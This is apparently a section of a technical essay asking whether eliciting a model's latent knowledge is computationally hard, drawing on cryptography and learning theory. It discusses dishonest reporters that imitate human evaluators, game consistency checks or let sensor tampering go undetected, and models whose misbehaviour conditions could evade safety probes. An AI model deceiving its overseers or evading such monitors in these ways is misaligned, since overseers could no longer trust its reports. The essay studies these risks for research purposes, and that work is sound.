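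A single failed search would not establish a statistical-computational gap, which concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on larger versions of the problem and record the computing time needed to reach the same accuracy. If the size doubled twice, an increase from 10 hours to 40 and then 160 would fit growth as the square of the size, which counts as efficient, while an increase from 10 hours to 100 and then 10,000 would fit exponential growth. Three sizes wouldn't prove either pattern, but they would show which is more plausible.

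None of the experiments above combines all these comparisons. The agents' search comes closest to varying the amount of computation while holding the weak labels fixed, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues have released its code and datasets. The main change would be to withhold the true scores until the search ended, so that the agents could not use them to choose their methods. At $22 per agent-hour, running searches of 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours at each of three label counts would cost about $100,000.

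## Does elicitation resemble the problems proved hard?

Five features account for most of the known statistical-computational gaps. Elicitation clearly has one of them, since the supervisor's errors depend on the input. For each of the other four, the evidence either suggests that elicitation lacks it or is incomplete.

| Feature | A problem it makes hard | Does elicitation have it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
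| Randomly placed structure | Planted clique | Probably not | Classifiers trained on some facts work on others |
| No useful partial progress | Noisy parity | Not on the tasks tested | Students reach many accuracies between chance and perfect |
| Noise that defeats algebra | Noisy parity, learning with errors | Noise, but no known algebra | Successful methods fit averages, which tolerate wrong labels |
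| Features not given | Sparse classification | In part | Linear classifiers find much of the truth, but not all |
| Errors that depend on the input | Learning halfspaces | Yes | People and small models both make patterned mistakes |

### How far the resemblance goes

In the planted clique problem, each clique is hidden at random, so finding one doesn't help find the next. Language models seem to store knowledge more regularly. Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear classifier on some factual questions, and it ranked answers to other questions well, which it could not have done if each fact were stored in its own random place. But this evidence comes only from facts that known methods can read. If a model stored a fact in a form that none of them could read, researchers would conclude that the model didn't have it.

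Noisy parity is hard because a set with nine of the ten positions right fits the labels no better than a set with none right. Most rules aren't like this. Servedio notes that the relevant inputs are easy to identify when the rule is monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Suppose the label is the majority vote of nine secret bits among 1,000, and noise flips 10% of the labels. Each secret bit agrees with the label about 61% of the time and every other bit 50%, so about 1,200 labels are enough to identify all nine with a failure rate below one in a thousand. Weak-to-strong experiments look more like the majority vote, since their students reach many intermediate accuracies.

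Algebra can recover a parity function from clean labels, but it fails when the labels are noisy. No comparable shortcut is known for elicitation, so there is no such method for noise to break. The methods that work on language models mostly fit averages over many labels, and random errors only shrink those averages.

Most weak-to-strong theory takes the strong model's features as given, as in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025). If the extractor also has to find the features, the problem begins to resemble those with statistical-to-computational gaps. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reviews these gaps for functions that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. But learning features isn't always hard. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that gradient descent can learn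 them from weak labels when the data contain signals of varying difficulty. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, part of the answer was not linear in the model's final features, but ordinary training on correct labels still found it.

Elicitation most resembles the problems proved hard when the errors in the weak signal depend on the input. UK AISI describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated across time and between judges. But the hardness theorems for halfspaces also require an input distribution that hides a secret direction, and nobody has shown that a strong model's features have such a distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same limit on cryptographic hardness results for neural networks. Those results show that expressive networks can encode hard prediction problems if the data may have any distribution, but not that practical networks are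 impossible to learn.

### Quick to compute, infeasible to learn

One argument for expecting elicitation to be easy is that the model computes its answers quickly, so a fast program for them exists, and extracting that program should be feasible.

Pseudorandom functions are the standard counterexample. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* defines them as a family of functions, one for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a random one, even if the algorithm chooses which inputs to query. Such functions exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

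Suppose the key has 128 bits and each output is a single bit. With 200 correct examples, the chance that any wrong key fits them all is about 2 in 10²², so the examples determine the key. Trying every key at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. Learning to predict the function without finding the key is no easier. A learner that did noticeably better than chance on new inputs would reveal that the function wasn't random, because nobody can predict a random function. *Aggregate Pseudorandom Functions and Connections to Learning* extends such hardness results to learners with several richer forms of access to the function.

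So a short computation can be infeasible to learn from its answers. But as Bogdanov and Rosen stress, the definition makes sense only if the key stays secret. A model that computes such a function has the key in its weights and the answer among its internal values. If someone can see those values, finding the answer may be easy, as it was for the parity that appeared among 1,000 features. Even if the answer were hidden among a trillion unrelated yes-or-no values, someone could find it by checking each value against 200 labels with 10% random errors. This would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ comparisons and fail less than once in a thousand attempts.

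The original argument therefore holds if the answer appears as a single internal value. It can fail if the model's behaviour depends on a fact that the model never computes explicitly. Paul Christiano's example, in the Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms, is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a below n, computes aⁿ, and passes n if the remainder after division by n is a. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

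No step of the test shows whether a number passed because it is prime or because of such a coincidence. Similarly, a predictor might forecast a reassuring camera image without any internal value that shows whether the scene is real. If no efficient method could tell the two cases apart, gradient descent could not find an honest reporter, so a loss function that rewarded honesty would not help. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations would then be useless.

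A better test exists for primes. The Rabin–Miller test also checks square roots of 1. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder could only be 1 or 560. Christiano knew of no function for which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient method can distinguish them. But he gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly while "different mechanisms" has no precise definition.

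### What pretraining had to work with

Gradient descent already found the strong model's knowledge, which suggests that the knowledge isn't hidden the way a cryptographic key is. For example, if pseudorandom functions exist, no feasible training process can learn one from examples of its outputs alone, so a network would contain such a function only if someone had built it in or the training data had revealed the key.

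Weak labels may not be enough to recover what a model learned in pretraining. If 10% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, they carry at most about 5,300 bits of information, while pretraining on trillions of words provides a prediction target at every word. Pretraining data can also contain intermediate steps. A network trained on running totals can easily learn a parity that no one could feasibly recover from only the raw bits and noisy final labels. A model could even learn a real encryption key that appears in its training data.

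Gradient descent also finds whatever lowers the training loss, which may not include what the extractor needs. Christiano points out that it might find the Fermat primality test without finding a stronger one, which is the position people were in until the 1970s.

ARC suggests, however, that the extractor could search for an explanation of the model's behaviour while the model is being trained. If the explanation of a 175-billion-parameter model needs no more than 175 billion parameters, an exhaustive search for it would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model. For the same to hold when training improves the model in small steps, each step would have to change the explanation by a similarly small amount.

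Explanations can be larger than models, though. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, about 200 bits describe the rules, but a regularity might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC replied that such a pattern can matter only if it appears often enough in the simulation, so a search that uses about as much computation as the simulation should find it too. ARC considered it plausible that finding an explanation never takes more computation than finding and running the model, but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

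### After identifiability

Choosing between the direct translator and the human simulator is a problem of identifiability, so it might seem unrelated to computation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give this view a formal basis in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, the evaluator is an engineer who labels code correctly during training but would miss subtler bugs elsewhere.

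Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system imitates the evaluator. The proofs assume that all systems make the best possible use of their knowledge, so they leave out computing limits.

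A method that does have a preference escapes the theorem. Besides penalties for complexity and computing time, Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour honest reporters, and found a counterexample to each:

- Penalise a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the final images, so an honest reporter can answer early. But if a robber has rigged the camera and not yet decided whether to steal the diamond, it is already clear what a person will believe. A dishonest reporter can answer even earlier.
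- Penalise a reporter that would work with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the images, so it works with almost any predictor. But it could memorise a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers for all others, which takes little memory if the predictor has a short description.
- Penalise inconsistency between answers to different inputs. A human simulator might report tampering in one case and miss it in a nearly identical one where the signs are harder to see. But a dishonest reporter could learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply.

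The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a follow-up idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to describe a random scene that fits the images.

Even if some preference singled out the honest reporter, someone would still have to find it. No general method for finding the simplest program that fits a set of answers can be efficient if pseudorandom functions exist. Given enough outputs of a pseudorandom function relative to the program's size, such a method would find a program that also predicts new outputs well, by the standard learning bound, and no efficient method can do that. In a milder example from Somerstep and colleagues, assumptions about mixtures of concepts make the right answer identifiable, but they call the procedure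 that finds it impractical to implement.

Computational difficulty can also help the extractor. If people check randomly chosen groups of inputs for consistency, a dishonest reporter may have to prepare for an exponential number of possible comparisons, and telling the truth could be the way to pass that takes the least computation. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, but they could not rule out a check that makes cheating take much more computation than honesty. The check would need questions that are hard for a human simulator and easy for a direct translator. An encrypted message might not work, because it could be too hard for both.

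So computation is irrelevant to the problem as first posed. It matters once someone adds a preference, and it can then help or hinder the extractor.

### Models of a fixed size

Any actual model has a fixed size, so a theorem about how difficulty grows doesn't show that extracting knowledge from that model is infeasible.

A problem of fixed size can still be too hard to solve, as the 128-bit key shows. Servedio gives about n^(0.6k) as the best known running time for learning a rule that depends on k of n random bits, from correct labels. With 1,000 bits and ignoring constants, 10²⁶ steps are enough to learn rules that depend on 14 bits. Rules that depend on 28 bits would take about 10⁵⁰ steps, which is beyond any realistic increase in computing power. At a fixed size, letting the learner choose the inputs can help more than adding computing power, because the time becomes polynomial in n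 and 2^k, and 2²⁸ is only about 270 million.

A polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that a method is practical either, as the estimator in prover-estimator debate shows. Predicting whether extraction is feasible for a given model would require concrete estimates of the computation needed, like those cryptographers make for particular key lengths.

### Pressure towards the hard cases

Optimisation might favour internal structures that are hard to read, whereas the discussion so far treats a model's structure as an accident of training. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) applies this idea to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features to detect deception. It argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model represents and what it says, and that training for coherent behaviour could remove the conflict. The conditions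 under which the model misbehaves might then become as complex as a pseudorandom function, in which case no efficient probe could predict them better than chance.

The theorem behind this argument covers predictors with only black-box access to the model. A probe reads internal features, which the network computes using its weights, including any key. A network that behaves differently under some condition has to compute whether the condition holds, and a probe might find that value directly. Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to full access, but leaves open how complex such conditions actually are. In the experiments, probes missed one of two small models that behaved almost identically. But both models misbehaved on one easily recognized topic, so it was easy to predict when they would misbehave. The result is evidence about what those probes measure, but it provides little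 support for a computational barrier.

UK AISI asks whether the known results on the hardness of detecting hidden triggers would still apply if interpretability research could describe a model as a small circuit that calls on a few poorly understood components. They might not, because most encryption techniques need large circuits.

### The missing reduction

Nobody appears to have published a reduction from a standard hard problem to a realistic elicitation task, and the existing results are only partial. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves cryptographic limits on what an evaluator can learn from a model's outputs, but for model classes built to be worst cases. It states that the limits don't imply that typical trained models resemble these worst cases, and leaves open whether statistical query or low-degree methods could give similar bounds.

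Joshi and colleagues study mixed reasoning traces, a setting closer to how people train language models. One version of their reduction starts from the decryption function of a lattice-based public-key cryptosystem. Anyone can produce correctly labelled examples of decryption without the private key by encrypting random bits with the public key. A learner that could predict the label of a new example could therefore decrypt other people's messages.

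Elicitation adds a strong model that already has the answer, which makes this kind of proof much harder to construct. The reduction would have to give the extractor a model that can decrypt, which nobody can build without the private key. Someone with the key could build it, but would then have to hide the key in the weights. Hardness proofs for extractors with full access to the weights therefore need cryptography that conceals how a program works. A realistic reduction would also need weights that ordinary training could produce and a supervisor who makes the kinds of mistakes people make.

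### Counting only what can be extracted

Whether a gap exists also depends on what "knowledge" means. Ordinary information theory ignores computing time, so an intercepted message in code contains a great deal of information about an opponent's plans even if nobody can decode it. Xu and colleagues use this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), and propose a measure that depends on who is reading. For a chosen family V of predictors, the usable information that X provides about Y is

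I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y using the best predictor in V that sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same average for the best predictor in V that doesn't see X. If V contains every possible function, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

Suppose Y is the parity of ten random bits among a model's features. The features contain one bit of information about Y, but a linear classifier can use none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation encodes an answer in a highly nonlinear form. Adding the parity as a feature raises the usable information to one bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the rule that processing data cannot create information, since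 the new feature only makes existing information easier to use.

Suppose a model "knows" only what some simple family of predictors, V, can read from its features. Then the parity example is no longer a failure of elicitation, because the model doesn't know the parity. But this measure of usable information uses the best predictor in V and ignores how much computation it takes to find it. If V contains every parity of ten bits, the usable information is again one full bit, although someone with only noisy labels still has to search through all the candidates. This definition therefore rules out gaps caused by the predictors' limits, but not gaps caused by the search.

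Finzi and colleagues go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) by defining epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It excludes anything that looks random to such an observer, including the output of a pseudorandom generator, even though a short key determines that output. They also argue that computation can create information for a limited observer, and that the order of data can matter. For example, someone who sees two large primes can easily predict their product, but someone who sees the product first can't feasibly predict the primes.

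Cryptographers have a definition that refers to extraction directly. In a proof of knowledge, a machine counts as knowing a secret if an efficient program, called an extractor, can obtain the secret by running the machine and rewinding it to an earlier state. In a typical protocol, the machine commits to a random number r, receives a challenge c and answers with r + cx, where x is the secret. If the answer is 131 when c is 3, the extractor rewinds the machine to just after it chose r and tries again with c = 5. If the answer is now 205, then 2x = 74 and x = 37. (Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single answer reveals nothing about x.)

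Anyone with a copy of an AI model can rewind it in the same way. But the extractor works only because the protocol fixes how the answers depend on the secret, and a language model's answers to ordinary questions may not depend on its knowledge in any fixed way. This kind of definition also rules out, from the start, any knowledge that no efficient program can extract.

Christiano and colleagues define knowledge more loosely, by how a model uses it. They give no formal definition, but one sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks a fact and, by tracking it, lowers the model's loss. A model could have such a feature even if nobody could find it. Christiano grants that if tampering and success are impossible to distinguish, the predictor in some sense doesn't know which one it is predicting. But an AI system that chose its actions using the predictor could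 still end up tampering with the sensors, and Christiano wants to prevent that whatever people call it.
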